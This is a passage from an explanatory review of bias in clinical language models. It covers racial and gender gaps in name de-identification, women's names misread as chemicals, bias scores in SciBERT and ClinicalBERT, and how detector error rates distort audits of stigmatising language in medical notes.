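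| NeuroNER | De-identification tool | 0.946 | 0.944 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | Commercial | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Stanza | General library | 0.678 | 0.881 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Google | Commercial | 0.609 | 0.869 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Philter | De-identification tool | 0.227 | 0.794 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| MIST | De-identification tool | 0.474 | 0.751 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| spaCy | General library | 0.917 | 0.629 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

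The race gap was statistically significant for every system except Philter, which relies on rules. Philter missed a fifth of all names, and most of what it removed was not a name. All three commercial services found White and Hispanic names more often than Black and Asian names. Averaged over the nine systems, recall was higher for very rare White names than for Asian names of medium popularity, so rarity alone does not explain the race gap.

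Gaps by gender were smaller, at 0.013 or less, and no system did worse on women's names than on men's.

Even a recall above 0.9 leaves names in many notes, and one missed mention can identify a patient. The notes contained about 7.3 mentions each. If misses were independent, flair would leave at least one name in about 17% of notes and NeuroNER in about 34%. The true shares are probably lower, since a system that misses a name once is likely to miss it again in the same note.

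### What names with other meanings explain

The names that the systems missed most often usually had another meaning in English. The two hardest were An Dizon and An Son, because the Asian first name "An" is also one of the most common English words. Cleveland Spikes, whose first name is also a city, was the fifth hardest.

A single name of this kind can noticeably affect a group's score. "An" is one of only 40 first names in the Asian group, so a system that always missed it would lose about 2.5 percentage points of recall for that group.

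Xiao and colleagues then compared the groups using only ambiguous names. They chose five first names for each group, including "Faith" and "June" for the White group, "Prince" and "Ivory" for the Black group, and "Long" and "Can" for the Asian group. They left out the Hispanic group because they found too few suitable names. Recall still differed between groups, although it should have been about equal if ambiguity were the whole explanation. For every system except Stanza, the groups ranked in much the same order as before. Xiao and colleagues conclude that names with other meanings help explain why the systems miss names, but not necessarily why they miss more names in some groups.

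That conclusion is reasonable, but the test does not rule out ambiguity as a cause of the race gap. It gave each group the same number of ambiguous names but did not match how ambiguous those names were. "Can" and "Long" are far more common as ordinary words than "Ivory" or "Prince". A system would need stronger evidence from the context to recognise "Can" as a person, by the same sense-frequency argument that applies to "discharge". A better test would match the names by how often each refers to a person in ordinary text.

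The surrounding text also affected the results. Most systems found a name more often when its usual gender matched nearby words such as "Mrs." or "son". They were therefore more likely to miss the names of patients whose names do not match the gender in their notes, including some transgender patients. Two of the hardest records contained long lists of injected medicines with names scattered among them, so the systems had almost no sentence structure to use.

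### Clinical text or diverse names

Training on clinical notes did not by itself make de-identification fair. NeuroNER was trained on the i2b2 2014 hospital notes and flair on names in news articles, yet flair had higher recall and a race gap less than a seventh as large. MIMIC's placeholders cannot explain this, because the i2b2 notes contain realistic invented names. But the two systems also differ in design, since flair uses XLM-R, a large general encoder trained on many languages, while NeuroNER uses an older type of network with fixed word vectors. Using a general encoder did not guarantee high recall either, since spaCy uses RoBERTa and had the lowest recall of all.

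A second experiment separated the effect of the text from the effect of the names. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned spaCy and NeuroNER on 1,000 passages, either i2b2 notes or Wikipedia articles. They filled the passages with 160 names, either the most popular or a diverse mix of ten from each of the 16 sets. They tested with the ten names left over from each set.

| Fine-tuning text and names | spaCy recall | spaCy race gap | NeuroNER recall | NeuroNER race gap |
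|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.623 | 0.027 | 0.953 | 0.044 |
| Clinical, diverse | 0.950 | 0.024 | 0.978 | 0.019 |
| Clinical, popular | 0.737 | 0.094 | 0.865 | 0.065 |
| Wikipedia, diverse | 0.830 | 0.071 | 0.943 | 0.041 |
| Wikipedia, popular | 0.492 | 0.059 | 0.777 | 0.062 |

Clinical text with diverse names worked best for both systems. The names mattered more than the type of text. Diverse names in Wikipedia articles gave higher recall and a smaller race gap than popular names in clinical notes. Clinical notes with only popular names raised spaCy's recall but more than tripled its race gap, and they lowered NeuroNER's recall by almost 9 points. With so few names repeated across 1,000 passages, the systems probably learned to recognise those names and relied less on context.

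Diverse names improved spaCy's recall much more than its fairness. Its race gap fell only from 0.027 to 0.024, a change smaller than the standard error of 0.005, and its gender gap rose from 0.003 to 0.012. spaCy missed far fewer names in total, so patients in every group were probably better protected, but the remaining errors were unevenly distributed. NeuroNER's race gap, by contrast, fell by more than half.

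Hartman and colleagues' results also show how much the names in the training data matter. The i2b2 2006 notes contain unrealistic invented names such as "FREIERMFETHBREUN". A network trained on those notes found 69.0% of the names in a collection of nursing notes, while the same design trained on the 2014 notes, which have more realistic names, found 92.9%. The two sets of notes differ in other ways, but Hartman and colleagues attribute the gap to the names.

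Software can avoid some of these failures by removing every name on a list, regardless of context. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), dictionary-based tools found 97% of the names in PhysioNet's nursing notes, while one transformer model trained on i2b2 data found only 39%. But a list protects only the people whose names are on it, and one that includes "An" and "Long" will remove many ordinary words.

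### Newer systems

In February 2026, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues tested newer models in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*. They fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT and ClinicalBERT on 1,000 MIMIC-III discharge summaries in which software had replaced the placeholders with invented American names, addresses and other details. All three encoders reached 0.99 precision and recall on similar notes. The researchers then replaced the American details with ones typical of other languages or countries, but kept the notes in English. The table gives recall on names only, first for women's names and then for men's.

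| Origin of names | BERT | ModernBERT | ClinicalBERT | Llama, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| French | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
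| Bengali | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

BERT found every British name but missed nearly half of the Bengali ones. ClinicalBERT (apparently Huang and colleagues' model) did far better than BERT on Hindi and Bengali names but worse on Mandarin ones. Its additional training on clinical notes therefore changed which patients' names were missed, and scores on American names alone would not have shown this. Zambare and colleagues did not check how many of the missed names were also English words, so the cause of the gaps remains unclear.

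Llama performed the most evenly, but it also removed a lot of text that identified nobody. Its precision was between 0.62 and 0.81 on the notes with French, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali details, compared with 0.99 for the encoders. Llama processed about 10 words per second, while BERT processed about 2,000. The encoders were fine-tuned, but Llama received only instructions and examples, so the comparison does not show what a fine-tuned model of that size could do.

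Training on more varied details nearly closed the gaps. When Zambare and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on all of the origins together, recall across all identifier types combined was at least 0.993. Recall stayed high even when they left the tested origin out of training. BERT's recall on notes with Bengali details still rose from 0.75 to 0.995, and ClinicalBERT's recall on notes with Mandarin details rose from 0.87 to 0.951. The result supports Xiao and colleagues' recommendation of diverse names. These figures may be somewhat high, because the software that supplied the names has few for some languages, and some Hindi and Bengali names may overlap.

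*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) reports that encoders mostly fail on unfamiliar written forms and on marking where a name or other detail begins and ends. Large language models more often find the detail but assign it to the wrong category.

Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) studied this second kind of error in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* They collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname "Adomite", for example, is one letter away from the mineral "adamite". They put each name into two-sentence passages that could describe either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of" Adomite at a work site. They excluded names that exactly matched another term, so the test measures the effect of similar spellings, not identical ones.

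Most models found at least 96% of popular American first names but far fewer of the ambiguous names. GPT-4o's recall fell from 0.98 on popular names to 0.69 on ambiguous ones, and was only 0.10 on names resembling minerals. The recall of flair, the best system in Xiao and colleagues' audit, fell from 0.97 to 0.83. The passages were deliberately difficult, and human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a sample of names that the models often got wrong. Newer models have narrowed the gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names, compared with almost all of the popular ones.

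Pham and colleagues' results matter for fairness because people with unusual names get less protection, and those people may be concentrated in some communities. The study did not compare racial groups or use hospital notes. If software mislabels a name as a place, it will usually remove the name anyway, but a name mislabeled as a mineral or a bacterium will probably stay in the record.

OpenAI built its Privacy Filter, released in 2026, by converting a generative model into one that uses context on both sides of each word and labels the whole passage at once, as an encoder does. The model description in FriendliAI's *privacy filter* warns that the model may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, do worse on the naming patterns of protected groups, and remove common nouns when the context is ambiguous.

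In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model on 32 datasets without fine-tuning it. On synthetic medical text, it found 81.8% of the personal details, but only 32.4% of what it marked was correct. Names were its weakest category there, with an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.50 for email addresses and 0.67 for account numbers. Uppala did not report results by race or gender, so the size of the gaps the description warns about is still unknown.

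### Women's names taken for drugs

In drug extraction, the unfairness can come from false alarms, where the software mistakes a person's name for a drug, instead of from missed names. For *A Comprehensive Study of Gender Bias in Chemical Named Entity Recognition Models*, Zhao, Niazi and Rios (2022) wrote five templates for sentences like "I think Karen is addicted to citalopram" and filled them with 200 chemicals and popular American names from 14 decades. This gave 2.8 million sentences for each gender. Since the two sets differ only in the names, any difference in precision shows how much more often the software mistakes one gender's names for chemicals.

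It mistook women's names for chemicals more often, probably because many women's names and chemical names have the same endings, as in "Caroline" and "morphine" or "Julia" and "magnesia". The generative models that mistook "dimicillin" for a real antibiotic relied on word endings in a similar way. Drug companies may add to the overlap, because earlier marketing research found that consumers respond well to feminine-sounding brand names.

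Zhao and colleagues looked for evidence of this in samples of 100 chemicals from three of their training collections. They found 1 brand name in CHEMDNER, 19 in CDR and 32 in their own collection of Reddit posts. The gender gap was smallest with CHEMDNER, as expected, but it was larger with CDR than with the Reddit posts, so the number of brand names can explain only part of the gap.

The researchers tested three ways of representing words, each in a general and a biomedical version, with the same labelling network on top. On average, precision was 0.0407 lower for women's names than for men's with the general versions, and 0.0242 lower with the biomedical ones. These averages suggest that biomedical training reduces the bias, but the pattern is different when the three methods are considered separately.

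| Word representation | Average gap, general version | Average gap, biomedical version |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, one fixed vector per word | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| Flair vectors, built from characters | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| BERT and BioBERT | 0.034 | 0.043 |

The biomedical version of Word2Vec had almost no gap because its vocabulary, taken from research articles, contains few first names. It had no vector for "Caroline" that could lead it to confuse the name with a chemical. BERT and BioBERT can represent any name, as a single token or a series of pieces, so they lack this protection, and BioBERT's average gap was larger than BERT's.

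That reversal depends on one of the four training collections, CDR, with which the gap was 0.068 for BioBERT and 0.014 for BERT. With the other three, BioBERT's gap was slightly smaller than BERT's, so the results do not establish that either encoder is fairer.

BioBERT made more false alarms than BERT with both men's and women's names. Its precision averaged 0.86 on sentences with men's names and 0.82 on those with women's, compared with 0.97 and 0.94 for BERT, and it was lower than BERT's with every training collection. Perhaps BioBERT is more likely to treat an unfamiliar word as a chemical because its additional training text contains many chemicals and few patients' names.

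#### What the Reddit posts show

Templates cannot show how the software handles what men and women actually write. Zhao and colleagues therefore labelled mentions of drugs and other chemicals in posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions where users often state their gender and age. The sample contained 1,501 mentions in men's posts and 1,774 in women's.

In the paper's table, all 18 combinations of training collection and word representation had a higher F1 on women's posts than on men's, and 17 had higher recall. Average F1 was 0.694 on women's posts and 0.669 on men's for the general versions, and 0.716 and 0.697 for the biomedical versions. The paper nevertheless concludes that most models did better on men's posts. The mistake may come from a change of sign, because the paper subtracts women's scores from men's for the templates but men's from women's for the posts.

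The errors on particular drugs were still uneven. The best models missed contraceptives 397 times in women's posts, while the most missed drugs specific to men, those for sexual function such as Viagra, were missed 75 times. These counts combine the errors of several models, so one mention can count more than once. They also don't account for how often each type of drug appeared, so they can't be used to compare recall.

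Ambiguity may explain some of the missed contraceptives. "Plan B" is a brand of emergency contraception and also an everyday phrase for a fallback, and "birth control" does not look like the name of a chemical. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a drug-safety team using one of these models could overlook many reports about contraceptives, even though the model's overall recall was higher for women.

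## Fairness audits that depend on the choice of encoder

A fairness audit may examine an encoder, for example by testing whether it links heroin addiction to men more than to women. An audit may also use an encoder as a tool, for example to search a hospital's notes for disparaging remarks about patients. In the first kind of audit, an encoder that cannot interpret clinical shorthand may look fair because it gets so little information from the test sentence. In the second, an encoder that mistakes a medical term for an insult may lead auditors to report a bias that the hospital's clinicians do not have.

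### The log probability bias score

Auditors usually examine an encoder with a fill-in-the-blank test. A simple comparison of "he" and "she" would mislead them, because a model may favour one pronoun whatever the sentence is about. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, corrected for this with the log probability bias score. They hid the pronoun in a sentence such as "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability that BERT gave to "he". Then they hid "programmer" as well and recorded the probability again, which shows how likely "he" is in that kind of sentence before the model has the job title. With p as the first probability and p₀ as the second,

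bias score = log[p(he) / p₀(he)] − log[p(she) / p₀(she)].

Take the template "___ has a history of heroin addiction" with invented figures. The model gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.10. With the addiction hidden too, it gives them 0.40 and 0.20. Then

bias score = ln(0.30/0.40) − ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.288 + 0.693 = 0.405.

The model favoured "he" by two to one before the addiction appeared in the text and by three to one afterwards. The score reflects only that increase, a factor of 1.5.

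The result of an audit can depend on the choice of measure. Kurita and colleagues first applied an older test, which compares the cosine similarities of word vectors, and found no significant bias in BERT in any of five categories. With their own score, they found significant bias in all five, including a link between men and careers.

A score above zero does not always indicate a stereotype, though. In the same paper, BERT linked 80.0% of a list of positive character traits more strongly to "he" than to "she", but also 78.9% of a list of negative traits. This looks more like a general lean towards "he" that the correction failed to remove, so comparing the scores of different attributes is safer than comparing each score with zero.

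### SciBERT before and after clinical training

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, used the score to measure how training on clinical notes changes an encoder. They took SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, and pretrained it further on about 2 million MIMIC-III notes. They then tested both versions on templates written like the notes, such as "this is a 82 yo ___ with a hx of cvd", where "yo" means year-old, "hx" history and "cvd" cardiovascular disease.

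The table gives the average score for male words minus the average for female words, so a positive number means a lean towards men. The last column shows how many of the patients whose discharge notes mention the topic were men.

| Topic | SciBERT | After training on notes | Men among these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | −0.11 | 0.54 | 57.4% |
| Heart disease | −0.13 | 0.62 | 58.7% |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | 1.07 | 56.3% |
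| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 0.04 | 0.72 | 51.9% |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% |
| HIV | −0.19 | 1.86 | 64.6% |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | 0.84 | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | −0.25 | 0.35 | 48.4% |

SciBERT's scores differed significantly between men and women for only two of the eight topics, heart disease and mental illness, and leaned towards women on both. After training on notes, they differed significantly for every topic except painkillers, and leaned towards men on all seven. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the gender balance of the notes.

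Part of the change may come from how well each encoder handles clinical vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues point out that the templates contain vocabulary much more typical of clinical notes than of scientific writing. If SciBERT had learned little about "htn" (hypertension), the term would hardly change its predictions about gender, and the score would stay near zero. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder without clinical training is fair.

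SciBERT was itself biased. Given a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent", it completed "sent to" with "hospital" when the patient was white and "prison" when the patient was Black. Because SciBERT is a scientific encoder, not a general one, the rise from two significant topics to seven measures the effect of adding clinical notes to scientific training. It does not show what would happen if an auditor replaced general BERT with ClinicalBERT.

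#### Gaps in 57 prediction tasks

Associations in a template matter most if they lead to unequal errors when the model is used. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze their clinical encoder and trained classifiers on its vectors, together with the patient's age and three standard severity scores. One classifier predicted death in hospital. The others covered 28 diagnosis tasks, each run once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note.

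They compared groups on recall and on specificity, the share of patients without a condition that the classifier correctly leaves out. The table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a significant gap and how many of those gaps favoured the named group.

| Group | Recall gaps | Favouring the group | Specificity gaps | Favouring the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
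| White patients | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 | 48 | 3 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 | 30 | 25 |

With 57 tests at the 95% level, about three gaps per group would appear by chance, so the four or five recall gaps for white and Black patients are weak evidence of a real difference by themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the ethnicity and insurance gaps remained after they corrected for the number of tests.

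The largest differences are between insurance groups, and the encoder may explain little of them. Patients on Medicare, which mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, usually had higher recall and lower specificity, as happens when a classifier gives one group higher risk scores and applies the same cut-off to everyone. Older patients have more of these diseases, and the classifiers also used age as an input. Hispanic patients had lower recall and higher specificity in every significant case. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the 57 tasks with SciBERT or BERT, so the gaps cannot be attributed to clinical training.

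An attempt to remove gender from the encoder had a weak effect. During pretraining, a second network was trained to predict the patient's gender from the encoder's output, while the encoder's weights were adjusted to make that harder. The number of significant recall gaps between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but specificity gaps stayed at 20 and gaps in how often the classifier predicted the condition stayed at 25. A new classifier could still extract information about gender from the encoder's vectors. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that hiding gender is the right goal in medicine, because it pushes a model towards predicting each disease equally often in men and women.

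### The 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, applied a similar method to the ClinicalBERT that started from BioBERT. The audit used 98 sentences from MIMIC-III notes and inserted one of eight descriptions into each, such as "white male" or "black female". The hidden word this time was the one describing the patient's behaviour. For most words, the score was

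log p(word | sentence, group) − log p(word | sentence, white male).

Soetan directly compared the probabilities of words about taking an active or passive part in care, such as "agreed" and "presented". The comparison needs no correction for a word's general frequency, because the same word appears in both terms.

ClinicalBERT gave "requested", "agreed" and "declined" lower probabilities for Black men and women than for white men. "Agitated" was less likely for Black patients but more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. Soetan then compared the direction of each difference with how often the word appeared in MIMIC-III notes about patients of that race. For example, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women. Of the 32 differences reported as significant,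 21 went in the opposite direction from the word frequencies in the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model amplifies bias itself and mostly did not inherit it from its training data.

The paper's figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Its lists of significant results contain 17 entries, not 32. The tables that compare the model with the notes have 20 rows, including some for words such as "cooperative" that produced no significant difference. If the directions of the 32 differences were random, 21 or more would be opposite to those in the notes about one time in 18.

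The pattern looks stronger in a recount of the 17 listed results, but the recount relies on published word frequencies that appear to come from a very small sample. Sixteen of the results can be checked against these frequencies, and 13 of those contradict the notes. Every figure for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 tokens, which implies a total of about 2,400 tokens, with "agitated" occurring once. The same arithmetic gives about 2,100 tokens for Asian patients and 13,000 for Black patients. "Agreed" seems to occur seven times in the notes about Black patients, compared with 6.7 expected at the rate for white patients. A difference of one occurrence in the notes would reverse 7 of the 13 contradictions. The paper also gives two sets of figures for "compliance", one higher for Black patients and one higher for white patients.

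The significance tests are also fragile. The published statistics for "confused" are consistent with a test on only five sentences. Soetan reports that all 17 results remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but the weakest has a p-value of 0.050, which could remain significant only if the correction covered just those 17. The word list and seven comparison groups allow for up to 112 tests, of which five or six would be significant by chance. Correcting for all of them would probably leave three or four significant results, all about "requested" and "agreed" for Black patients, which are worth a larger follow-up study.

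A deeper problem with the comparison is that the frequency of "refused" in all notes about Black patients is a poor measure of what ClinicalBERT could have inherited. Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's admission records, which were not part of the model's training text, so the model could learn a link between race and "refused" only from passages that mention both. Soetan acknowledges that the frequencies ignore context and that phrases like "the black male patient" may be rare in real notes. The counts may also mix senses, since intensive-care notes can mention a "difficult" airway or the "compliance" of a lung.

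Finally, the audit did not compare ClinicalBERT with general-purpose BERT or BioBERT. ClinicalBERT was trained on books, Wikipedia and PubMed before clinical notes, so an association that contradicts the notes could come from those earlier sources. Running the same sentences through all three models would show at which stage of training each association appeared.

### Inherited or amplified associations

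The 2020 and 2026 studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about where bias comes from. One predicted gender from a disease, and the other predicted behaviour from race and gender. Gender is also easier to trace to the notes, because pronouns reveal it throughout the text.

The figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model exaggerated some patterns in the notes. About 56% of MIMIC-III patients are men. If m is the share of men among patients with a given condition, a model that exactly matched the notes would have a bias score of about

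ln[m / (1 − m)] − ln[0.56 / 0.44].

For HIV, where m is 0.646, this gives 0.36, but the measured score was 1.86. For hypertension it gives almost zero, because the share of men is about the same as in the whole hospital, but the measured score was 0.84. For mental illness it gives −0.31, but the measured score was 0.35, which has the opposite sign. The calculation is rough because it assumes that, without the diagnosis, the model would assign a 56% probability to the patient being a man, matching the hospital's share. Assuming an even split would leave the same three mismatches. The model may therefore have learned a general lean towards men as well as associations with specific diagnoses.

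Fine-tuned classifiers can show weaker associations than their training data. van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, fine-tuned or reused three encoders to predict diagnoses and death from MIMIC-III admission notes. They changed only the gender, ethnicity or age in 9,829 test notes. Gender differences in the training data were about ten times as large as those caused in the predictions by changing the words.

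That study also shows how much an audit can depend on the encoder. BioBERT, PubMedBERT and CORe, a clinical model built on BioBERT, share BERT's design, and their accuracy scores for diagnoses were within a point of each other (82.8 to 83.8 out of 100). Yet the predictions of PubMedBERT, the most accurate, changed far more with the patient's gender and ethnicity. Its probabilities for many diagnoses were lower when the note described the patient as transgender, a description that applied to only seven cases in the training data. CORe's probabilities for many diagnoses, and to a lesser extent BioBERT's, were lower when a note mentioned that the patient was African American. Van Aken and colleagues did not include general BERT.

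Even models trained on the same notes can differ in measured gender bias. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2021) compared ClinicalBERT with BioWordVec, which gives each word one fixed vector. BioWordVec showed more gender bias for mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits. The paper measured bias as the average absolute cosine similarity between each term and a gender direction. Typical cosine values vary between models, so some of the difference may be due to scale.

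Sogancioglu and colleagues also distinguish accurate associations from conflicting ones. A vector for breast cancer that lies closer to "female" matches the medical facts and could help a classifier. But the models placed depression closer to "male", although doctors diagnose major depression more often in women. Auditors cannot distinguish these cases from a bias score alone, so they also need figures for how common each disease is in each sex.

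These studies suggest that clinical training changes an encoder's gender associations, often moving them closer to those in the notes. They do not show that ClinicalBERT's racial associations come mainly from the model.

### Detectors that misread clinical words

Other audits use language software to examine clinicians' writing. In *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, Markowitz analysed more than 1.8 million notes from one large US hospital and found that physicians focused more on women's emotions than on men's. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) reports 2.59 times as many stigmatising labels per chart for patients with symptomatic HIV as for patients without HIV, and 3.82 times as many for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) extends this kind of audit to notes that an AI system drafts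 and a clinician finalises.

The accuracy of such results depends on how well the software recognises remarks about a patient. "Aggressive" can describe a patient or a tumour. "Compliance" can mean following medical advice or how easily a lung stretches. The simplest audits look words up in a list. *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* (2023) treats "complains", "claims" and "insists" as signs that a physician doubts the patient, but "complains of chest pain" is also a standard way to report a symptom.

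*Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* (Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues, 2023) measured how often listed words have the stigmatising sense. Annotators labelled about 5,000 matches for these words in notes from Johns Hopkins hospitals and about 5,000 in MIMIC-IV. Some matches had nothing to do with a patient's character, as in "test claims submitted to insurance" and "lives on pleasant avenue downtown". The table shows the share of matches that were negative about a patient.

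| Type of word | Johns Hopkins | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility and obstinacy, such as "claims" and "insists" | 92% | 91% |
| Compliance with medical advice | 71% | 56% |
| Descriptions of behaviour and manner | 41% | 56% |

The last group includes words of praise, so low figures are expected there. For compliance, a plain word count would give about 141 matches for every 100 negative remarks at Johns Hopkins and 180 in MIMIC-IV. An auditor comparing the two hospitals this way would find a difference of more than a quarter even if their clinicians wrote negative remarks equally often.

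An encoder can use the context to remove many of these false matches. Harrigian and colleagues fine-tuned general BERT and ClinicalBERT on the labelled matches, including up to ten words on either side of each match. The table gives F1 averaged over the possible labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Credibility, Hopkins | Credibility, MIMIC | Compliance, Hopkins | Compliance, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
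| Most common label for each word | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| General BERT | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The differences between the two encoders were not significant, and on descriptions of behaviour they scored the same. Harrigian and colleagues suggest that the task may require more understanding of social bias than of clinical jargon. They also found that classifiers worked best with the matched word's own vectors, and they compare the task to choosing between the senses of a word. For this one ambiguity problem, fine-tuning seems to have made up for most of what general BERT lacked.

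Moving a detector to another hospital affected its performance more than the choice of encoder did. A ClinicalBERT detector trained on Johns Hopkins notes scored 0.70 on credibility in MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.78 for one trained on MIMIC-IV notes. Performance fell significantly in all six transfers between hospitals. One cause was that intensive-care notes often describe relatives, because the patients are too ill to speak, and the Johns Hopkins models classified these remarks as if they were about the patient.

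#### Sentiment tools in intensive care

Sentiment tools, which score text as positive or negative, make similar errors. Weissman, Ungar and colleagues (2019), in *Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods*, ran six general tools on 793,725 MIMIC-III notes. One tool's word list marks "right" and "patient" as positive, but in the notes "right" usually refers to a side of the body and "patient" is a noun. The list marks "bs" as negative, probably because it is a vulgar term in product reviews, but clinicians use it for breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar. It also marks "soft" as positive, which suits a soft abdomen but not a "soft tissue pus collection".

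A group whose notes contain more physical examinations could therefore appear to receive warmer treatment. Correlations between the six tools' daily scores ranged from about 0.09 to 0.68, so two auditors using different tools could reach different conclusions from the same notes. Five of the tools used word lists, and none was a BERT-style encoder.

The scores do contain some information about how ill patients are. *From Sentiment to Signal* reports that, in a cohort of 27,477 patients, those with more positive nursing notes had a lower risk of death. But adding sentiment to a standard severity score raised predictive accuracy only from 0.809 to 0.819, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A link with survival also does not show that a tool can measure clinicians' attitudes to patients.

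Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, tested models with medical training against clinicians' labels. On physicians' notes, the models averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 35% for a word list designed for intensive care. That comparison used only 17 notes, on which all five clinicians had agreed. Across the full set of 300, the clinicians agreed only slightly (kappa 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They judged whether the writer thought the patient was improving, which is simpler to judge than whether the writer respected the patient. The study did not test a general encoder, so it cannot show how much the medical training helped.

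### How detector errors create or hide a gap

A detector makes two kinds of error, and both change the rate that an audit reports. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of stigmatising notes that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of other notes that it leaves alone. The audit then reports

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Consider an invented audit of two groups. In both, 5% of notes contain stigmatising language and the detector's sensitivity is 0.90. Its specificity is 0.98 for group A and 0.94 for group B, perhaps because group B has more lung disease and the detector misreads "compliance". The observed rates are

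A: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.064

B: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.102.

The audit reports rates of 6.4% and 10.2% for the two groups, but their true rates are equal. More than half of the flagged notes in group B are false alarms. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would only give more precise estimates of the wrong rates.

Specificity affects the observed rate more than sensitivity does because most notes contain no stigmatising language. If 5% of notes contain it, losing one percentage point of specificity raises the observed rate by 0.95 points, while losing ten points of sensitivity lowers it by 0.5 points.

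If the error rates are the same in both groups, a real gap shrinks. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap.

Suppose the true rates are 5% in group A and 10% in group B, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.94 in both groups. The measured rates would be 10.2% and 14.4%. The gap would fall from 5 percentage points to 4.2, and group B's rate would appear to be 1.4 times group A's when it is actually double. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the gap would be only 2.7 points.

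The same reasoning applies to the HIV result from *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*. If the classifier's error rates were equal for patients with and without HIV, the true ratio was probably higher than 2.59. If it more often misclassified neutral statements about taking HIV drugs as criticism, the true ratio could be lower.

An auditor who knows both error rates for a group can recover the true rate:

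true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For group B, this gives (0.102 − 0.06) / 0.84 = 0.05. Each group's error rates have to be estimated separately, from notes that people have labelled. Specificity is easier to estimate than sensitivity. With 500 clean notes, a specificity of 0.94 has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. But 500 random notes would include only about 25 stigmatising ones, so sensitivity would be much less certain. Researchers who label only the matches from a word list, as Harrigian and colleagues did, cannot tell how many stigmatising remarks the list missed.

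### What an auditor can claim

An auditor who runs a general encoder over two groups' notes can claim that the encoder's output differs between them, but needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity for each group to claim that the clinicians' language differs. Without those figures, finding no difference is not evidence of fairness either, because missed remarks shrink real gaps and unequal false alarms can cancel them out. Audits that compare frozen vectors need additional checks because they may treat "combative" and "not combative" as similar. Audits that signal race through names also need them, because encoders' errors on names affect the results.

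Switching to a clinical encoder may reduce the false alarms caused by medical senses of words, especially if the auditor has no labels for fine-tuning. But the encoder also carries associations from its training notes, most of which come from one Boston hospital. If those notes link a diagnosis to men, a detector built on the encoder could treat a patient's gender or diagnosis as evidence, and its error rates could then differ between groups for a new reason.

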